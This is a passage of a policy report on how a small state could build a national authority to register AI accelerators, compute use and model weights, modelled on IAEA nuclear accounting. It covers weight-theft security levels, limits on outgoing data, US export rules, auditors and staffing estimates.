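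The list of restricted models worth guarding also changes as published models improve. US government evaluators judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to a US model released about six months earlier, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A US export rule issued in January 2025 and since withdrawn exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one. A register could do the same, but overall capability is a rough test, because an older closed model might still be better than any published one at a dangerous task such as finding software vulnerabilities.

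If a model is stolen but only one criminal group has a copy, guarding the remaining copies still keeps the model from other groups. Once the weights are freely available online, the authority can remove the model from the register and record why. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

### What the register could establish

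RAND's recommendations are for AI companies, and the withdrawn US rule imposed conditions on data centres. Neither included a national register of weights. The register described below combines their security measures with nuclear accounting practice.

| Record or control | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model, storage site and responsible person | Where the operator says the files are, and who answers for them | That no other copies exist |
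| File fingerprint | That a file is identical to the registered one | That a different file contains a different model |
| Access log | Which accounts opened the file, and when | Who was really using each account |
| List of encryption key holders | Who can make a stored copy readable | That the weights are safe while the model runs |
| Limit on outgoing data | The shortest time in which the file could leave through that connection | That nothing left another way |
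| Incident report | That the operator noticed a problem | That an operator with no reports had no problems |
| Proof of deletion | That a particular copy is gone | That it was the last one |

The first row can be complicated because one company may own the model, another may rent the accelerators, and a third may own the building. Each site therefore needs one named person responsible for the file, with a deputy, and the operator should report any change of staff within days. Otherwise the register may end up listing someone who has left, as the hospital ledger lists a retired physicist.

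The register could list stored files and the sites permitted to run them. It does not need separate entries for running copies, because their number changes with demand. If 8,000 accelerators serve the 1-terabyte model in groups of 16, for example, there are 500 copies in memory.

The authority should know who holds the encryption keys and how many people must approve their use, but it should not hold the keys. An office with the keys to every restricted model in the country would be an obvious target, and the government might be tempted to use them. RAND warns that weights are significantly harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have used state power for such operations at home.

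### Limits on outgoing data

RAND sees an advantage in the size of frontier models, because moving terabytes without permission is easier to notice or prevent than moving a short document. An operator can make unauthorized transfers harder still by limiting how much data each connection may send.

The US rule, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), required a limit on every connection through which someone could reach the weights. It set a stricter condition for any connection fast enough to transfer the weights out within six months. For a 1-terabyte file, the threshold is about 0.5 megabits per second, one twenty-thousandth the speed of the 10-gigabit link.

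Ordinary customer traffic can exceed this. If 1,000 people each receive 50 tokens a second, and each token takes four bytes, the service sends 1.6 megabits per second, which over 58 days adds up to as much data as the model contains. A limit low enough to protect the weights for years would make the service unusable, so the rule required these faster connections to offer only a few functions, such as answering a user's question.

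Maintenance connections can have much lower speed limits. At 10 kilobits per second, copying the file out would take about 25 years. The operator can enforce such a limit in hardware, so that changing a software setting does not remove it. Limiting connection speed is probably the most useful technical control in the table for a small state, because an official can test the speed without understanding how the model works. She would still need to know that the operator had shown her every connection.

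### Incident reports and deletion

A lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence of security. RAND notes that most long-running intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the best-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public.

Operators should report a suspected theft within hours, even if they do not yet know what the intruder took. The report can prompt other data centres to look for the same intruder, though it can't bring back a stolen copy. The authority should punish late reporting more severely than the breach, or operators will have a reason to keep quiet.

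Proof of deletion matters when a contract ends or a data centre replaces its disks. An official can watch a machine shred a disk. If the weights were encrypted, destroying every copy of the key has the same effect. Either way, the official can confirm the deletion only of the copies she was shown, and a forgotten backup may remain. She should compare the deletions with the register and with the operator's backup records.

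### How fingerprints change

A file fingerprint is a hash, the short code described earlier for checking network traffic. It is the same length for a 1-terabyte model as for a one-page letter, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from it, so the authority can keep fingerprints without holding any models. A machine that reads 2 gigabytes a second would take just over eight minutes to fingerprint the 1-terabyte model.

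Deployed model weights usually stay the same for a long time. *CloakLM* (2026) describes them remaining unchanged across millions of requests, often on rented or shared machines. If a weight file's fingerprint changes without a recorded update, the operator should have to explain the change.

Routine work also changes fingerprints, however, even when the result is recognisably the same model.

| What the operator does | Effect on the numbers | Fingerprint |
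|---|---|---|
| Makes an exact copy | None | Same |
| Converts the file to another format | Same numbers, arranged differently | Different |
| Compresses the model by rounding its numbers | 0.7312 might become 0.73 | Different |
| Fine-tunes the model (trains it further on new examples) | Some or all change, often slightly | Different |

Changing even one parameter in a trillion produces a fingerprint that looks unrelated to the old one. Matching fingerprints are therefore strong evidence that two files are identical, but comparing fingerprints cannot show how similar two different files are.

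To partly address format conversion, the authority could require operators to compute the fingerprint from the numbers in a fixed order instead of from the whole file, so that the layout no longer matters. This doesn't help with rounding or fine-tuning, because they change the numbers themselves. Comparing the numbers or outputs of two models could show that one probably derives from the other, but someone would need access to both, and the result would be a judgement of similarity.

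The register should therefore record which version each file came from. If a developer supplies one original, four compressed versions and 20 versions fine-tuned for customers, the authority has 25 fingerprints for one model, or 300 a year with monthly updates. Software can track these easily, but only if operators report each new version when they make it.

The authority would also have to decide when a modified version becomes a different model. The US rule continued to control restricted weights after fine-tuning or compression. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) says the rule exempted a closed model based on published weights if the extra training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training total, whichever was higher. The imagined state's 20,000 accelerators could perform 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks, so the authority would need the records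 of training and use to apply such a test.

### RAND's security levels

The question of how well a site protects a file needs a different kind of scale. Much of the current vocabulary comes from RAND, which drew on interviews with 32 experts and a list of 38 ways in which attackers might obtain weights. It defined five levels by the attackers that a system could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs. Measures include access logs and some encryption.
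- SL2: professional hackers making a moderate effort. The company keeps weights only on servers and monitors copies across its network.
- SL3: criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Storage is centralised, few people have access, and they can use the weights only through restricted software.
- SL4: most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups. Weight storage is isolated, and hardware limits outgoing data and protects the logs.
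- SL5: top-priority operations by the most capable state institutions.

The gap between SL2 and SL3 is especially relevant to custody because RAND did not design SL2 to stop a technician who already has permission to open the weights file, even if the data centre has excellent passwords and encryption.

RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. If the imagined state wrote only "SL3" into a licence, an operator and an inspector could disagree in good faith about whether a site met it. The law would have to name specific measures and ways of testing them. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has begun turning the highest level into requirements for data centres.

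By early 2026, some developers had committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, roughly equivalent to SL3, while others had made no public security commitment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A developer's commitment may not bind a data centre that rents it machines. Before a restricted model arrives, the state could ask the developer which security level it has promised and require the local operator to show that it meets that level.

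Protecting a weight file doesn't protect the knowledge used to make it, and a register of files can't cover that knowledge. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that valuable techniques may be in documents, code or people's memories, and that some can leak in a brief conversation.

### The US export control on weights

The 2025 rule would have imposed the first export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025). It covered unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. When BIS issued the rule, it believed no existing model met these criteria.

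Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination, with exemptions for the United States and 18 partners, including Japan and the United Kingdom. BIS would normally have refused a licence to companies headquartered anywhere else. The rule also covered weights made abroad on chips under US export control. If a local company in the imagined state had trained a closed model of that size, its weights could have come under US law.

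A data centre outside the partner countries could have stored restricted weights only if a company from the United States or a partner country owned or operated the centre. It would also have had to use dedicated storage devices, vet its staff and pass a yearly outside assessment. In the imagined state, the foreign-owned data centre might have qualified, but the telephone company and the university would not have.

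BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. BIS (2025) argued that the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The control formally remained in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS removed it along with its extension to foreign-made weights, according to National Law Review.

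The rule that replaced it concerns access to computing power. It can require a data-centre operator to get a licence even if the operator had no part in importing the chips, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But the requirement depends on whether companies from China and certain other countries use the chips, and the rule sets no requirements for how an operator should store a model.

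In June 2026 the US government also tried a different kind of control, when the Commerce Department sent the American developer Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could receive its Mythos and Fable models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter treated even online access as an export, contrary to the department's earlier advice on cloud software. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. The department exempted some trusted partners two weeks later, and access to Fable returned on 1 July. One of Anthropic's customers has challenged the order in court.

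Switching off an online AI service stops customers from using the model but leaves the stored weights in place, so the small state would still have to guard any copy in its territory. It also can't rely on American rules to define which models need guarding, because the US dropped one definition in 2025 and imposed another by letter in 2026.

### State inspectors or accredited auditors

The 2025 rule would have required outside assessors to carry out a yearly security check. The assessors would have needed accreditation from FedRAMP, the American programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, and experience certifying a cloud provider at FedRAMP's highest level. BIS could have asked to see the result.

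A small state has good reasons to use such auditors. Few people have the skills to test a data centre's defences, and most of them can earn far more than a regulator pays. One audit can also satisfy several governments and customers. RAND's benchmarks include mandatory external reviews at SL2 and, at SL3, an elite outside team with access to the system's design and code.

An auditor who depends on the operator for next year's contract may be reluctant to fail that operator. A certificate describes the site only at the time of the audit. The state may also have no one who can tell a thorough report from a superficial one. If a foreign government accredits the auditors, it also decides what they look for.

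State inspectors can arrive without notice, question employees and punish an operator that lies. They can compare their findings from all three data centres, and what they learn stays in the country. But an inexperienced inspector might approve a badly protected site, and every extra person with access to sensitive systems adds some risk. A developer may also worry that the government wants the model for itself.

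Auditors should probably test the defences while officials check the register. The authority should choose the auditor, decide what the audit covers and receive the full report, even if the operator pays. Changing auditors every few years would reduce the risk of an auditor becoming too close to an operator.

Officials need persistence more than technical skill for their part of the work. They can pick a few servers at random and have the files fingerprinted on equipment that both sides trust. They can also check the list of people with access to the weights against the current staff list. If six of the 40 people with access left the company last year, the authority has found a serious problem without testing any software.

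Neither group is likely to catch the most capable foreign intelligence services. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that data centres may be unable to withstand such attackers. The state can limit its potential losses by letting each site store only the models it has shown it can protect. If a developer says its model needs SL4 and the local data centre has passed an audit only for SL3, the authority should refuse to let the data centre store the weights. Customers in the country could still use the model over the internet.

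## The law, staff and outside help a small state would need

A small state would need an office with legal powers, trained staff and a secure budget to keep records of AI chips, compute use and model weights. If the office can forbid a data centre to store a model, it must know enough about the site to make that decision and be able to defend it in court. Most of the design below is an inference from IAEA guidance for nuclear authorities and is untested for AI.

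### The six review areas applied to AI

The six areas that IAEA advisory teams review in a nuclear accounting system also suit an AI authority.

| Area | Minimum for the AI authority | Nuclear failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | Power to enter any site with covered accelerators, demand records and fine those who refuse | Gaps in nuclear law in about a quarter of states |
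| Accounting and reporting | An opening declaration for each record, and staff who can test it against outside evidence | 20 states with nuclear facilities could do little to validate operators' figures |
| Export and import controls | Serial numbers from customs before a consignment leaves the port | Egypt's first inventory left out imported uranium |
| Information system | One secure database that names a responsible person for each entry and flags missed deadlines | 18 states sent declarations significantly late, ten of them not for the first time |
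| Inspections | Visits without notice, and a standing procedure for admitting foreign inspectors | Three states kept inspectors out of parts of declared facilities |
| Resources and training | At least two people able to do each task | A quarter of states with small quantities protocols had no responsive contact |

Apart from Egypt's, these failures are in the IAEA's report for 2019.

IAEA reviewers ask whether a nuclear authority can issue binding rules, enter premises at any time, demand documents, require prompt notice of losses and punish people who disobey. An AI authority needs the same powers, including over businesses that hold no licence. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Establishing and Maintaining State Safeguards Infrastructure* (2018) explains that regulations can reach companies that licences can't, such as those that make nuclear equipment but handle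 no uranium. For AI, the unlicensed businesses would include repair workshops, freight agents and resellers of computing time.

The guide also notes that laws are usually harder to amend than regulations. Parliament should therefore put the duty to declare, the right of entry and the penalties in the Act, and leave the list of chips, the thresholds and the forms to regulations. If the Act named the H100, Parliament would have to amend it with every new generation of chips.

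According to a case study in the same guide, the American regulator inspected 73 sites after accounting problems at the Millstone nuclear plant and found violations at all but 17. Every site with a violation had failed to take a complete physical inventory. The problems were with loose fuel rods, fragments and instruments, while intact fuel assemblies were in order. The closest equivalents in a data centre are modules removed from servers for repair, so an inspector should probably start in the spare-parts store.

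The AI authority can't check imports alone, because customs officers see the shipments first. To prepare for giving up its small quantities protocol, one state in the guide set up a committee under the prime minister. The committee drew up written agreements between the nuclear authority and the customs office, the foreign ministry and the universities. The AI authority would want similar agreements with customs, the company registry and the electricity supplier. Each should specify who sends which data, how quickly, and whom to call if the data don't arrive.

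### Independence from the largest operator

The foreign company owns 85% of the imagined state's accelerators and probably employs most of the people in the country who know how to run them. If the authority picked 297 chips at random to check, about 252 would be at the company's site. If the company did not cooperate, it could delay nearly everything the authority does.

According to the IAEA, an authority's independence depends on how its leaders are appointed and dismissed, to whom it reports, how operators can appeal, whether it has its own expertise, and whether its funding is reliable. The ministry it belongs to also matters. One state moved its nuclear authority from the trade and energy ministry to the environment ministry because of the old ministry's connection with the nuclear industry. The AI authority should likewise be outside the ministry that attracted the data centre, whose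 officials may have promised the company lenient regulation.

Some nuclear authorities raise part of their budget from fees. With a yearly fee on each accelerator, one company would pay 85% of the total, and the authority would lose most of its income if that company left. It would be safer for operators to pay the fee to the treasury, and for parliament to set the authority's budget several years ahead.

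A small state can't quickly solve its shortage of experts with money. The IAEA suggests that a new nuclear authority hire specialists from the country that supplied its reactor, or people who have recently retired from other states' authorities. For AI, the equivalent of the supplier country would be the home country of the chip designer or the data centre's owner. Experts from there would know the equipment well, but their government might have its own interest in what the authority finds. These experts could train staff and write procedures, while local officials decided on licences and fines.

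The state should also train its own people. One authority in the guide pays for new employees' graduate degrees and requires them to stay for twice as long as the degree took. An engineer with a two-year master's degree would have to stay four years. The foreign company could still hire her after that, so the state might also bar officials, for a year after they leave, from working for an operator they regulated.

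Nuclear authorities often turn to universities for technical help. In the imagined state, the university runs one of the three data centres, so its engineers could help check the other two but not their own.

The company can threaten to move its accelerators to another country. An authority whose only sanction is to close the site will probably never use it, so it needs smaller penalties, such as a fixed daily fine for a late report and a much larger one for turning inspectors away. Neighbouring states could also share an authority. Nuclear safeguards allow this, and the European Commission has the main responsibility for safeguards in the European Union, as the IAEA's guide for states with small quantities protocols explains. A shared authority would regulate several large operators, and none of them could get easier rules by moving from one of these states to another. But the states would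 have to let each other's officials into their data centres.

### How many people the work would take

At 40 checks a day, one inspector would need about 7.4 days for a round of 297 chip checks, which is a very small part of the job. The table assumes an ordinary year in which 600 accelerators arrive and 600 leave. The task times are guesses, though the stocktake time is based on American nuclear inspections, which typically took two people four days.

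| Task | Assumption | Person-days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chip checks | Four rounds, with inspectors working in pairs | 59 |
| Yearly stocktakes | Two people for four days at the large site and two days at each small one | 16 |
| Imports, returns and scrapping | 60 consignments, half a day each | 30 |
| Computing-time logs | Seven days per site per quarter, including re-run samples | 84 |
| Custody of weights | Two visits per site by two people for two days; ten days on auditors' reports | 34 |
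| Legal work | Half a post | 100 |
| Database and its security | Half a post | 100 |
| Reports and matching with exporters | Ten days per quarter | 40 |
| Training | Eight days for each of five people | 40 |
| Incidents and unexplained gaps | Five days a month | 60 |
| Total | | 563 |

If one person works 200 days a year, this comes to about 2.8 full-time posts. The estimate for the logs is the least certain, because no authority yet reviews such records routinely. If that work took three times as long, the total would be 731 days, or 3.7 posts. If the foreign company replaced all 17,000 of its accelerators in one year, the 34,000 arrivals and departures, in consignments of 200, would add only 85 days. The first year would take more work because officials would also have to write the rules and test the opening inventory.

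The best available evidence on staffing is a survey of five unnamed states in the IAEA's 2018 guide. Multiplying the number of operational staff by the average share of their time spent on safeguards gives a rough number of full-time posts.

| State | Accounting areas | Staff | Time on safeguards | Full-time posts | National inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 in facilities, 2 elsewhere | 2.5 | 50% | 1.25 | 6 |
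| 2 | 8 in facilities, 1 elsewhere | 5 | 60% | 3.0 | 15 |
| 3 | 2 in facilities, 1 elsewhere | 3 | 60% | 1.8 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 outside facilities only | 4 | 25% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 in facilities, 1 elsewhere | 2 | 20% | 0.4 | 0 |

State 2 is the closest match for the imagined state. It lists about 21,350 batches of nuclear material in its facilities and reports about 7,000 lines of inventory changes a year, compared with 20,000 accelerators and 1,200 changes in the imagined state. State 2's five people spend 60% of their time on safeguards, and the estimate is that five people could do the AI work in 56% of theirs. The estimate is therefore at least plausible for the register.

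The comparison is too favorable to the AI authority in one respect. State 2 also reports about 58 other inspections a year, presumably by the IAEA, which give it a second chance to catch mistakes, and the AI authority would have no such backup. The survey average is also a poor basis for planning, because states 4 and 5 carry out no national inspections, and nobody in state 5 has the authority to do one. Their offices may well send reports on time, but they cannot check on site whether the figures are right.

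The imagined state would probably need five or six people even if the job didn't fill their time, because a lawyer can't stand in for a database engineer and the work would stop if the only person who understood the logs resigned. Most of them could spend the rest of their time on related work, such as telecommunications or data protection, just as nuclear accountants also work on radiation safety. When the American regulator had to inspect 51 more sites quickly, it hired recent retirees and borrowed staff from its regional offices. A small state has no regional offices, so it should arrange in advance for a neighbour to lend it inspectors.

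### Three levels of duty

Many states have far fewer accelerators than the hypothetical state, and asking all of them to keep three records and employ five officials would be wasteful. The limits below are illustrative.

| | No large computing site | One hosted site | Several sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | States with fewer than 500 accelerators in total | States with more than that, nearly all in one data centre | States like the imagined one |
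| What the state declares | An opening list of accelerators and owners; yearly imports and exports; plans for new sites | All three records | All three records, transfers between sites, and customers who use more than one site |
| Access | Short-notice visits | Visits without notice | Visits without notice, to all sites on the same day if necessary |
| Staff | Two people, part-time | About 2.4 full-time posts | About 2.8 full-time posts |

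The workload barely falls between the last two levels. If the imagined state had only the foreign company's data centre, it would have fewer chip checks and two fewer sets of logs, but it would still need the lawyer, the database and the reports. It would also be harder for officials to be independent, because they would have no other operator's records to compare with and no other company to learn from. Such a state has the strongest case for sharing an authority or using foreign reviewers.

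The lightest level should avoid the flaws of the original small quantities protocol, under which the IAEA received no opening inventory and could not check whether states still qualified. In effect, a state stayed exempt for as long as it said it qualified. A state that says it has no large computing site should therefore have to list what it does have and let someone check.

The revised protocol allows such checks. *Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement (CSA) with Modified Small Quantities Protocol (mSQP) Basics* (2020), the US National Nuclear Security Administration's guide for these states, lists confirming that the state still qualifies as one reason for a visit, and says that the IAEA typically gives at least a week's notice. A week is reasonable for uranium shielding in a hospital, but a company could move several hundred accelerators out of the country in that time, so a visit to check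 them would need to come within a day of notice.

The limit should also apply to the national total, as it does for nuclear material. If the limit were 500 accelerators per site, a company could put 499 at each of seven sites and have 3,493, more than enough for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

New sites need to be reported early, as nuclear facilities are under the revised protocol. The natural time to report a data centre is when the developer applies for a large electricity connection, because someone outside the company then has a record of the plan. The heavier duties should start automatically when a state passes the limit, just as a small quantities protocol stops operating without a new negotiation when a state outgrows it.

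The lightest level is worth getting right in the first agreement, because states can be slow to adopt revisions. Twenty years after the IAEA's Board revised the small quantities protocol, 11 states still had the old text. AI hardware will probably go through many generations over a similar period.

### Outside help

The IAEA's advisory missions and COMPASS are a good starting point for helping a new AI authority. The sequence below keeps their main steps but changes some details that weakened them.

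For the self-assessment, the authority writes three or four pages on each of the six areas, as nuclear authorities do, and lists the gaps it knows about. Meanwhile, the organisers collect delivery figures from chip manufacturers and exporting governments so that the reviewers can ask about accelerators the authority does not know about.

A review mission brings in four to seven experts for about a week. They should include a data-centre engineer, a customs specialist, a lawyer, a security auditor and at least one official from another small state. The team, not the host, should choose at least one of the sites and watch inspectors carry out an unannounced check there. Checking fifty accelerators would be enough to show whether the guards let the inspectors in and whether the serial numbers are readable.

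Each target in the workplan should describe a working record. By month 6, for example, customs could be sending the authority serial numbers for 95% of consignments within two working days. By month 12, inspectors could have completed a round of 297 unannounced checks and explained every mismatch. By month 18, the authority could know the identity of every customer that uses more than 500,000 chip-hours in a quarter.

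The authority could have several partner governments, as in COMPASS, and might learn customs work from one and log review from another. The home country of the data centre's owner should not be the only partner, because the authority may have to fine that company. A partner state with a similar number of officials would often be more useful than one with a famous AI laboratory.

The original agreement should set a date for the follow-up mission, perhaps two years after the first, so that the visit does not depend on a new request from the state. The organisers should publish combined results for all participating states so that donors can see which kinds of help work.

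Like COMPASS, an AI programme would probably depend on donors. Some of them, such as governments that export chips and companies that sell them, would have a direct stake. A pooled fund would be acceptable if donors had no say over which states received help or who reviewed those states. It would not be acceptable for an operator to fund the team that reviews its regulator.

### What has no AI counterpart yet

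No treaty requires a state to count its AI chips, account for computing time or register model weights, and no international inspectorate exists to check the figures. By contrast, the IAEA applied safeguards in 183 states in 2019, with €142.9 million from its regular budget for verification and another €20.2 million in voluntary contributions.

There are also no common forms for AI registers like the ones used for nuclear accounting reports. If one country's register recorded server numbers and another's recorded module numbers, nobody could match the first country's exports with the second's imports. A few governments could agree on a form with little effort now, before each of them builds its own database.

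The lack of trained reviewers would take longer to fix. An AI team would have to combine people from customs, cloud security and nuclear accounting, most of whom have never worked together.

In late 2026 the closest substitutes are national measures, such as the American reports on chip shipments and Malaysia's planned disclosure law. In the meantime, a small state could pass its own law and open its own register. It could also swap reviewers with a neighbour, giving both countries some outside criticism at little cost. Neither step would produce a conclusion that a distrustful foreign government had to accept.

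### National authorities in proposed agreements

Some proposals for an international AI agreement would give national authorities a large role. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that an international agency could harmonise and monitor countries' AI regulation. A state would be allowed to import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulatory regime.

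Making chip shipments depend on certification would be a much stronger incentive than a recommendation from an IAEA team. An official who wanted a second colleague could tell the finance ministry that the country's next shipment of accelerators depended on it. Governments might aim for the certificate and neglect the counting, so certification would have to depend partly on unannounced checks at data centres. Chip-exporting countries would also have much influence over which states passed.

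*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assumes deeper distrust. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and verify the limits by tracking chips and checking their use. Under this agreement, a national authority's register would mainly give outside inspectors a starting point. This is closer to how the IAEA treats national nuclear accounts.

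A small state would need much the same records under either proposal. The certification scheme depends more on the quality of the state's officials, while the coalition's inspectors would need access to the state's data centres even if those officials were excellent. A state that opens a register now should therefore write the law to allow foreign inspectors later.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

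Countries with nuclear weapons face the least demanding nuclear safeguards. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have voluntary agreements under which the IAEA chooses which facilities to safeguard from a list that each state offers, and in 2019 it applied safeguards only at the facilities it had selected. A similar AI agreement would count the imagined state's 20,000 accelerators and leave the largest developers' home countries mostly alone. That would be unfair, and it would also miss most of the risk from very large training runs. The accounting does not require this division, and an agreement could begin with the countries that have the most chips. But those countries would have to consent, and the nuclear precedent gives little reason to expect them to accept the same checks as everyone else. This objection is much weaker against a domestic register, which a small state can use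 without any treaty to apply for chip licences and answer accusations of smuggling.

Accelerators are also a weaker sign of danger than uranium. An inspector who finds highly enriched uranium knows it is close to usable in a weapon, whereas the same accelerator can train a translation model or one that helps to attack computer networks. Counting accelerators can only put an upper limit on the computing a site could have done. As developers learn to train capable models with less computation, that limit will become a poorer guide to what the models can do. The authority can lower its thresholds, but each reduction brings in more small owners and more checks. These weaknesses are a good reason to record computing time as well, and to treat the chip register as a list of places to look.

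Many states have done badly at much easier tasks than accounting for 43 million chip-hours, such as sending the IAEA a list of a dozen radiography cameras. That record may be a poor guide to chip reporting, because most of the states that sent nothing in 2019 had little or no nuclear material and little to gain from reporting. A state with 20,000 accelerators has operators who already keep inventories, and it may lose access to new chips if it can't account for the old ones. It is also more likely to have the money for a competent authority. But that authority would oversee a much richer company than a weld-inspection firm, so failures would probably come less from neglect and more from pressure.

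The nuclear comparison is least reassuring when a government itself decides to cheat. The IAEA reported that it had been unable to verify anything in North Korea since April 2009 and could only monitor the country from outside, for example through satellite images. A national AI authority could not stop its own government from cheating either. Exporting countries could cut off new accelerators and repairs, but the 20,000 already installed would keep working, probably for several years.
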